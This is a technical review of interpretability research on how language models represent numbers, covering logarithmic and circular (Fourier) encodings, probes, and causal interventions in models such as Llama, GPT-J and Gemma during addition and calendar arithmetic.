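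On a logarithmic line, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000, so small numbers get more room. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models space numbers this way. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten and projected the models' vectors for them onto the direction along which the vectors varied most, rather than training a probe to predict the logarithm. The ratio of each gap between groups to the one before would be 10 on an evenly spaced line and 1 on a logarithmic line. It was 1.05 for Mistral-7B and between 0.54 and 1.33 for five other models, which is roughly logarithmic, although in Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were barely in order.

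Mistral's ratio depends heavily on the choice of direction. It rose to 14.9 when AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the direction that varied most closely with the numbers. Random strings of letters also lined up by length in Mistral and in Pythia, another open model, almost as neatly as the numbers did. Part of the numbers' alignment may therefore reflect how many tokens each number has.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the distances between the representations of all pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best-fitting layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves accounted for 14% to 32%. Cacioli links this to the frequency of numbers in text, which falls roughly as a power of their size. A system with limited precision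 does best to use most of it for small numbers, which occur most often.

Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which they did not. A search using these 26 numbers would have missed the most common patterns anyway, because every one above 10 except 15 is a multiple of 10, and all multiples of 10 fall at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

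The representations of numbers in ordinary text fall less neatly along a line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from web pages and sorted them by order of magnitude. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, linear probes predicted the order of magnitude of new examples with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69, but the average vectors for successive orders of magnitude formed no clear ordered curve.

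Even a good linear encoding of a number's logarithm is too coarse for exact arithmetic. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes for the logarithm on Mistral-7B and got a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. For the number 570, an error of 2.3% is about 13, which is more than the difference between 570 and 580.

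### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, read each digit separately. For a digit d in base b, they trained two linear probes to output

cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)

and took the digit from the angle of the resulting point. They trained these circular probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others.

In base 10, the probes got every digit of a new number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number (base 2,000) were right less than 1% of the time. Precision could explain that difference, since neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle of ten, while neighbouring numbers are 0.18 degrees apart on a circle of 2,000. Most other bases also stayed below about 20%, which precision does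 not explain, because digits in base 9 or 11 are nearly as far apart as in base 10. Single-digit tokens can't explain the base 10 result in Llama 3 either, because its tokenizer doesn't split numbers into single digits.

These digit circles may be the same as the familiar Fourier features. The circle for the units digit is the one with period 10. On the circle with period 100, the numbers from 40 to 49 lie between 144 and 176.4 degrees, and the target for the tens digit 4 is 144 degrees. Rotating the circle back by 16.2 degrees puts all ten numbers within 16.2 degrees of the target, inside the 18-degree boundary with the next digit. The circle with period 1,000 gives the hundreds digit in the same way, with an even smaller margin.

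A linear probe reads a digit from a circle better when it picks one of the ten digits than when it outputs the digit as a quantity. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared several probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. Each probe had to read the hundreds digit of the model's answer from the model's vector at the equals sign. A linear probe that gave the digit as a quantity did badly at every layer. A circular probe reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, and so did a linear classifier that computes one weighted sum for each digit and picks the largest. A straight cut can separate any one digit on a circle from the other nine, even though no direction rises steadily all the way around.

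Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, read whole numbers from embeddings with a similar probe. It reduces an embedding to 100 coordinates and compares them with a vector for each candidate number, built from a fixed table of sines and cosines. A model has only one embedding for each number, so they tested the probe on numbers that were not in its training set. It identified those held-out numbers almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and did better than probes based on the value, its logarithm or its binary digits. When they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero, so the probe's flexibility alone cannot explain its success.

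OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings had little wave-like structure and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any smaller OLMo 2 model. Accurate addition evidently doesn't require clear waves in the embeddings, although later layers could still create such waves.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to later layers and to sentences on subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its sinusoidal probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and the weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on sentences. The embeddings of all eight models compared had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

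### How one vector supports several readings

A vector with several thousand coordinates has room for a line and many circles, and each method gives them different weight. Suppose that the line and the circles lie in perpendicular directions, and that each circle has radius R. The squared distance between the vectors for n and m is then

(log₂ n − log₂ m)² + Σ 2R²(1 − cos(2π(n − m)/T))

where the sum runs over the periods T. If R is 0.5, each circle adds at most 1 to the squared distance, while the line adds up to about 100 between 1 and 1,000. A comparison of distances like Cacioli's would find little except the logarithm. A probe for the last digit can give the line no weight at all and read the circle with period 10 perfectly.

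The disagreement over whether language models encode numbers linearly or logarithmically is partly about terminology. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding is linear, but they meant that a linear probe can read a number's logarithm. A logarithmic curve also looks straight over a short range, since its slope changes by only 2% between 500 and 510.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found separate directions for two properties of the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics. The direction for size and the direction that separates odd from even numbers were 88.8 degrees apart, so reading one property hardly interferes with reading the other. Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone doesn't show that training separated them.

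The way a number is written also affects how language models compare it with others. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. A combination of two distances described the answers well: the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one number into the other.

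### A spike without a readable remainder

A linear probe can fail to recover a number's last digit from an LSTM's embeddings even when their spectrum has a stronger spike at period 10 than a transformer's. Spikes are far more common than digits that a linear probe can read. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text. These included transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words around it. The same spikes appeared in the counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

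To compare spikes with probes, Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Their linear probe computes one weighted sum for each remainder and picks the largest. They scored it with Cohen's κ, which measures agreement above chance:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. At period 10, a κ of 85% means the probe gets 87% of last digits right.

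| Source of the number vectors | κ at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, trained with the optimizer Muon | 85.4 |
| Transformer, trained with AdamW | 72.1 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent design), AdamW | 80.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (another one), AdamW | 69.7 |
| word2vec (an older word-embedding method) | 29.3 |
| LSTM, AdamW | near 0 |
| How often each number occurs | near 0 |

The fairest comparison for the LSTM is the transformer's 72.1%, since both used AdamW. An LSTM with 4 layers did no better than one with 12, so depth does not explain the LSTM's failure. But κ rose to 39% when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output.

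Embeddings can contain information even when a probe's κ for it is low. The Muon-trained transformer's κ at period 5 was 63.5%, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. But the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so the probe for last digits would give that remainder correctly at least 87% of the time. The direct probe does worse because it has to use the same weighted sum for numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8, and the embeddings don't group those numbers together.

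### Scatter that hides a period

Fu and colleagues explain the gap between spikes and probes with a theorem, whose proof uses embeddings that consist of a single coordinate. Take the numbers from 0 to 999, and write each as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is the number of complete tens. The embedding is

e(n) = Ar + Bm

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so nine cuts separate all ten last digits. If B is 31 instead, 7 is still at 35, but 17 is at 66 and 27 is at 97, and the numbers ending in 7 are scattered along the whole line. Each last digit then appears about equally often in any long stretch of the line. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches, so it gets about 11% right.

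The total power at period 10 and the shorter periods that fit into it is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit. These averages are 5 apart for any value of B, and changing B changes only the scatter around them.

But the scatter does appear elsewhere in the spectrum. A short calculation shows that the strength at period 10 is proportional to A, while the strength at neighbouring periods is proportional to B/10. The spike is therefore about 1,700 times as high as its surroundings when B is 0.03, but only 1.6 times as high when B is 31. The formal proof assumes that B is greater than 9A, in which case the spike, if there is one, is at most 1.1 times as high. So the theorem shows that power at a period is not enough for a probe to work. The LSTM provides the evidence that even a prominent spike is not enough.

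A prominent spike can appear despite heavy scatter more easily when there are many coordinates, because the spectrum adds up the strength of all coordinates regardless of direction. A linear probe needs a direction in which the class averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them. By that measure, the LSTM's embeddings were about a hundred times worse than the transformer's. Their scatter was very uneven across directions and obscured the periodic signal.

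The list of number frequencies fails for a simpler reason. If round numbers are common and all others are equally rare, the list repeats every ten numbers, so its spectrum has strong spikes, but it doesn't distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

### Where readable remainders come from

To find out what a transformer needs to learn from text, Fu and colleagues altered the training data or limited how much of it the model could see at once.

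| Change during training | κ at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (1,024 tokens of context) | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | near 0 |

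The spectrum had nearly the same spikes in every case. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce spikes, but readable remainders depend on the words and other numbers nearby. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of these models on long sums, the one that had been trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one trained on text with random numbers. Readable remainders may have helped, but the random numbers would also have kept the model from learning anything else about how numbers behave.

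These results weaken one argument for universal number representations. Štefánik and colleagues found the same dominant frequencies in different models, but models trained on similar text could share those frequencies just because the same numbers are common in that text. The accuracy of their probes is stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues' probes on eight published models, from 124 million to 671 billion weights, also had nearly perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after division by 7, scores were near chance in every model except the largest, DeepSeek-V3, where κ was 84.4%.

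Training on sums alone can also produce remainders that probes can read, depending on how the tokenizer divides the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits to a token. The last token of the answer is the sum of the addends' last tokens, modulo 1,000. The earlier tokens follow the same rule, with any carry added. Models trained with either Muon or AdamW developed sharp spikes and almost perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe read the last digit correctly for 84% of the test numbers.

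If both addends and their sum are single tokens, the sum never wraps around, which would explain why the periods in such models varied from run to run. Training with Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 10, and training with AdamW produced a rule that generalized from one random start but not from another. The probes for remainders were near chance, and the circular probe's accuracy was 11%. Some of these models may still use waves with other periods, as the two-digit subtraction network did.

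When the task favours certain periods, they depend on the number base. Remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 could be read from models trained on six-digit addition in base 15, but no remainders could be read from models trained in base 16. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because addition modulo 15 splits into independent problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, while addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is a power of 2. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned circles for addition modulo 113, which cannot be split either because 113 is prime.

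### Information that a model does not use

A probe that works on new numbers and fails on shuffled ones is good evidence that the vectors are organized by the property it reads, but the model may not use that property. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on Mistral-7B's activity at the end of the question identified the larger number 96% of the time. The model itself was right 50% of the time, because it nearly always named the second number.

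Sun and colleagues found something similar with addition problems, which they balanced so that Gemma answered half of them wrongly. Their probes still recovered the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time. The addends were readable by layer 5 but the sum only much later, which suggests that the model had computed at least part of the answer, and that the probes weren't just reading the addends and adding them.

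Information can also remain in places where it no longer has any effect. Zhu and colleagues could read an addend's value at every later token in the prompt. When they patched in activity from a problem with a different addend, the answer changed if they did so at the number itself or, in later layers, at the final token, and hardly at all elsewhere. Cacioli shifted activity along a direction for size while Llama compared two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the model's choice about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed the choice only 1.2 times as much. (Cacioli derived each direction from 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which leaves many other directions that would fit equally well.)

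Representations can also affect a model's answers when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching object tokens in the middle layers changed the answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same tokens, but patching them had no effect.

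Two of the number probes did lead to successful interventions. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe decoded the wrong values from Llama 3 1B's embeddings for 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted those embeddings until the probe decoded the right values, and the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

Levy and Geva used their circular probes to change digits inside Llama 3 8B. For example, in the prompt "375 + 0 =", they reversed the signs of the tens digit's two coordinates, which moves the digit halfway around its circle and should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases when they changed the tens digit and 15% when they changed the units or hundreds digit, and it came close in about half of all cases. A similar change based on a straight-line representation worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore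 affect the answer, but the many failures suggest that the model also represents the number in other ways, or had already passed some information about it to later positions.

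## What happens to the answer when the representation is changed

Interventions have had larger effects than Levy and Geva's edits of single digits when researchers changed more of the model's activity or chose more carefully which directions to change. These interventions have also come closer to explaining how a language model adds two numbers.

### Removing long or short waves

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers up to 260. Every answer was a single token from 0 to 520. They first multiplied the output of each attention step and each MLP by the model's final matrix to see which answers that output alone would favour. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and most MLPs also favoured numbers close to 108. The attention outputs mainly favoured numbers with the right remainder after division.

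To test whether the model needs these patterns, Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the outputs in every layer. Their filter replaces an output with the nearest vector whose logits contain no waves in a chosen range of periods. They counted periods of 10.4 or less as short, a range that includes 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. Without a filter, the model's accuracy was 99.7%.

| Filtered outputs | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
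|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers fit the idea that long waves give the size of the sum and short waves give its remainders. Removing long waves from the MLPs typically made answers off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing short waves from attention led to errors smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly handles the remainders. The table supports the claim about size better than the claim about remainders. Removing the short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 points if attention still has them, but by 51 points if they have already been removed from attention. The MLPs evidently carry a good deal of information about remainders, which the model can do without only if attention supplies the same information.

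The filter can also miss information that affects the answer, because the final matrix determines what it removes. A middle layer can hold information in directions that the final matrix does not use, and the filter leaves those directions unchanged even though later layers can convert the information into logits.

The short waves come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, on addition from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings, kept those fixed and started all other weights at random, it reached 100% from each of five random starts. Good embeddings are therefore enough to make an exact method learnable, but the experiment replaced everything in the embeddings at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the circles alone.

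### Replacing a number with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark replace GPT-J's vector for the first addend with their helix, which has a straight coordinate and four circles. For example, if they insert the helix for 37 into a problem that ends in "+45=", the logit of 82 should rise.

The table compares the helix with four alternatives by how much each raises the right answer's logit at the best layer. The first is the real vector for 37, which sets an upper limit. The second keeps the helix's circles but drops its straight coordinate. The third uses the real vector's first nine principal components, the directions along which the number vectors vary most. The fourth is a polynomial in a, with terms up to a⁹.

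| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the real vector's effect, and the polynomial has 37%. The principal components are a demanding comparison because they contain the model's actual activity, whereas the helix contains only values computed from a formula. The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of the fit, and it failed when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

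In multiplication and division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the vectors contain useful information that the helix does not capture.

Dropping the straight coordinate has little effect, but this is only weak evidence that GPT-J hardly uses it, because the circles-only fit can partly replace that coordinate. The circle with period 100 goes round only once between 0 and 99, so it also contains a rough measure of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the direction of its sine in GPT-J's vectors is similar to that of the straight coordinate.

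### What remains unproved about Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds these helices with Clock, the method of adding angles that researchers first described in small networks. They divide it into four steps:

1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
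4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

The evidence covers the inputs and outputs of each step. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 84% of the heads' total contribution, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried a and b. At some layers, a helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did.

Results for individual neurons are consistent with this. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average activity, and the model still solved 80% of the problems. They then replaced the pre-activations of the kept neurons with fitted lines and waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved about three quarters of that performance. The pre-activations depend mostly on waves in a and b up to layer 18, and mostly on waves in a + b from layer 19 on.

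(Five of the 20 heads took the finished sum from earlier MLPs and passed it on to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, some of the remainders that Zhou and colleagues found in attention outputs may come from MLPs.)

Kantamneni and Tegmark show helices for a and b before step 3 and a helix for a + b after it, but they could not isolate the multiplication in between. They suspect that the model uses the identity for cos(x + y), but other correct methods can have the same inputs and outputs. Pizza, for example, also starts with two numbers on circles and can end with their sum on a circle. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the helices than for Clock in particular.

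The helix for a + b also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that other researchers had found neurons in a Llama model with patterns unlike those in GPT-J, and had interpreted these neurons as separate rules of thumb. In an Alignment Forum summary of the work, Kantamneni writes that language models probably combine several algorithms, and suspects that Llama's different type of MLP makes it rely more on other algorithms.

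### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 in base 10 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Engels and colleagues had found that models of this kind represent the months on a circle, but Llama does not get its answer by moving six steps around that circle, which would lead directly from August to February.

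Its mistakes already suggest this. For intervals of up to 24 months, the model got every question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later year. If the model computed the answer on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

To find where the model combines its two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions of the residual stream carry a given quantity. Suppose some directions carry the starting month. If one takes the question "two months after April" and replaces the activity along those directions with activity from "six months after October", the model should answer December, which is two months after October. The replacement is

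new h = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h and h′ are the vectors for the two questions and the columns of R are the directions. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts R until as many swaps as possible give the intended answer.

The search pointed clearly to the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, at the last token, eight of the 4,096 dimensions were enough to swap the starting month in 93% of new cases, and another eight were enough to swap the interval in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the final answer worked in 85% of cases. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. In ordinary addition, swapping the final sum after the MLP worked in 97% of cases, but swapping the two addends separately before it worked in only 62% and 64%.

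A probe finds the months circle at the month's token throughout the layers, but at the last token it finds the circle reliably only around layers 22 to 25, well after Llama has combined the inputs. So Llama computes the sum without the circle. The circle may still help to turn a sum of 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step.

### Moving sums between tasks

If Llama finds the month six months after August by first computing 14 and then converting it to February, its activity for that question should be interchangeable with its activity for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by replacing activity in each task with activity from the other, along the directions that carry the answer in either task.

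When researchers moved activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. The transfer worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

In the opposite swap, moving activity from the question "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made the model write 14 (8 + 6). The swap produced different answers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, and it never made a month more likely as the answer. For questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap made it write the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

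Swapping in the activity for "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the most likely answer. If answers like 114 are counted as successes, the swap from months gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases.

The echo is exactly 100 away because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found for sums in this layer (periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). The sums in questions about months never exceed 36, so Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has no need to represent the hundreds there. When activity from a question about months replaces that of an ordinary sum, no wave with a longer period distinguishes 14 from 114.

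The echo also limits how much can be missing from the swapped activity. With only periods 2, 5 and 10, the number 14 would tie with 24, 34 and so on, so something in the activity must determine the tens digit. Periods 20 and 50 together would be enough, since they leave ties only between numbers that differ by a multiple of 100.

### Steering with circles learned from sums

The swaps show that the same directions work for sums and months, but not that the circles in those directions matter. To test the circles, Feucht and colleagues took their cosine and sine probes, trained only on ordinary sums, and used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, four months after March corresponds to the sum 3 + 4 = 7. Turning every circle to the angle for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July.

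On average across all questions, the probability moved to the intended answer. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and results varied by question. They could steer "seven months after January" to most targets but "three months after January" to hardly any. Goodfire says in a footnote to its own account that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete". If later layers read the sum only from these circles, a change at the natural radius should be enough. The old sum probably survives elsewhere in the vector, and the enlarged circles outweigh it.

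The weekday results were less tidy. When Feucht and colleagues swapped activity from weekday questions into sums, the answers were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best when they counted from Saturday as 0, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The two numberings may still be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16. For weekdays, they steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where the numbers 10 to 16 fall on the same points as 0 to 6.

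### Twenty-eight neurons that multiply

Llama's MLPs can multiply more directly than the ReLU layers in most small networks. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input h and multiplies them, after passing one of them through an activation function:

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The weights g form the neuron's gate. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. Near zero it is roughly x/2. So if the gate receives a small wave in a and the other sum is a wave in b, the neuron outputs about half the product of the two waves.

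Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for neurons that write mainly into the directions that encode the answer. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. All but one of the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. The table shows the model's accuracy after changes to only the layer 18 MLP.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
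|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than silencing them, probably because their combined output then points to the opposite side of each circle and promotes wrong answers. The model still answers half of the hour questions correctly without the 28 neurons, so other parts must also be able to contribute to the sum.

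The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. For instance, a neuron whose activity repeats every five numbers writes to the circle with period 5. In one of these neurons, the gate responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the other weighted sum responds to intervals of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Their product is large for six hours after 15:00, where the answer, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

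Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its circle, and the arrows from a group of neurons add up to one that points roughly to the answer. No single neuron gives the remainder for every problem. When the problem was to find the time four hours after 18:00, the summed arrows pointed to 22 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate weighted sum for each input. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums respond to both numbers, which may be related to the difficulty of swapping one addend without the other.

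Two of the 28 neurons encode only whether a number is odd or even. Setting just those two to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. This is direct evidence that the small circles sharpen the answer, as the arithmetic of four circles suggests. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the model's additional errors were on large addends, so the threshold for choosing them may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

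Feucht and colleagues therefore explain more of the addition step than Kantamneni and Tegmark did with GPT-J. They identify neurons that can multiply, show which inputs many of them use, and show that the model depends on them. They do not derive the sum from the neurons' weights, which Yip and colleagues did for ReLU networks that learned modular addition.

### A model whose circles barely steer it

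In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of search to Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it sums and differences between 0 and 99, either as text or as pictures. Changing the representation along 22 directions in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer, was enough to swap the complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the format and the operation.

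Gemma's results lie on visible circles in the late layers, as Llama's do. To test whether the circles matter, Juan and colleagues sorted the learned directions by how closely they line up with the circles and then swapped only the 11 closest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered about 84% of the effect of swapping all the directions. In Gemma it recovered about 23%. The other 11 directions in Gemma recovered only 7% by themselves, so most of the effect depends on having both halves together. (The measure counts only complete correct answers, so the two shares need not add up to 100%.)

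Steering along the circles themselves showed a similar difference between the models, producing the intended number in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance.

The 84% and 23% are not quite comparable, because 11 directions are more than two thirds of the 16 that Llama learned but only half of Gemma's. Even the directions closest to the circles lie mostly outside them. By squared length, an average of 13.1% of each direction lies within the circles in Llama and 2.6% in Gemma. Still, the difference in steering is large and does not depend on how many directions one counts. Fu and colleagues found spikes in spectra where a linear probe could not read the remainders, and in Gemma the circles are also clearly visible but barely affect the answer.

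One possible reason is that Gemma has to write 52 as a 5 and then a 2. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into nine that line up with the differences between the ten digits' logits and 13 that the output matrix cannot read at all. They then took the nine from a problem with the answer 52 and the 13 from one with the answer 57. The first digit stayed a 5, and the model wrote 57 in 69% of cases. The 13 hidden directions thus hold the digit that is due next. (A filter like the one that Zhou and colleagues used would not touch them.)

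If a state represents the current digit separately from the next, the model may make little use of circles that represent the whole number. But this cannot be specific to layer 43, because steering along the circles also failed at the other layers and positions that Juan and colleagues tried.

An intervention can also fail because the researcher has the right structure in the wrong coordinates. Directions that Juan and colleagues learned from text recovered only 53% of the effect on pictures of the same type of problem. After they rotated and rescaled the change to fit the picture format, it recovered 91%.

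### When an edit creates a state the model never has

If an edit gives the expected answer, the altered activity can produce that answer, but the model may not normally get the answer this way, because an edit can put the model in a state that never occurs on real inputs.

Changing a representation that lies on a circle can easily move it off the circle. With period 100 and radius 1, the number 0 is at (1, 0) and 25 is at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from 0 and the second from 25 gives (1, 1), which is 41% too far from the centre and represents no number. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that swapping single coordinates between points on almost any shape will eventually produce a point off that shape. They also measured such departures for several standard methods, including a version of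 distributed alignment search.

Swapping both coordinates of a circle together avoids this problem, but it returns when several circles represent the same number. If an edit moves the circle with period 10 to 4 but leaves the circle with period 2 on "odd", no number matches both, although each circle looks normal on its own.

Some of these departures are harmless because later layers do not use them. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate connections that are normally inactive and can still lead to the expected answer. Reaching the answer through these connections refutes a claim about how the model normally computes, but not the narrower claim that a certain edit controls the output.

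*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that changing a representation can produce the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". When they trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways, except where they had disguised the pathways as normal neuron activity. The search keeps any direction that produces the right answer, including directions that use shortcuts.

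Checking how far an edit lies from normal activity did not expose the shortcuts. On the pronoun task, the misleading edits were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen had more success when they limited each neuron later in the network to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then checked whether the decision stayed the same. This worked well unless every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, as when one circle indicates 4 and another indicates "odd".

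The problem looked much rarer in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended noticeably on neurons outside their normal range. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were more concerning. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the genuine directions, it still found edits that worked, and about 30% of the successful edits on "is" and "are" at the last token depended on out-of-range neurons.

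By this standard, the evidence on Llama varies in strength. Steering at ten times the natural radius is the most open to doubt, since it deliberately puts the circles far outside their normal range. The helix test on GPT-J is less open to doubt. It also creates an artificial vector, because it leaves out everything the formula doesn't capture, but a shuffled helix creates one too and had no useful effect.

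The swaps between months and sums are the hardest results to explain away as the effect of a hidden route. Feucht and colleagues trained the directions for months only to change months, yet when they moved activity from a question about August into a sum, the model produced 14. A hidden route would have to turn each such question into its correct sum by accident, and also keep 9 apart from 21 when both lead to September. The swaps are not perfectly natural either, since they also produce echoes at 114, but an echo exactly 100 above the answer is to be expected if the edit leaves out a long period and gets the others right.

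A useful next test of the steering would be to limit later neurons to their normal range, as Liu and Chen did. If Llama still answered June with this limit, the tenfold strength would be much less of a concern.

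## A language model comparing a character count with a line width

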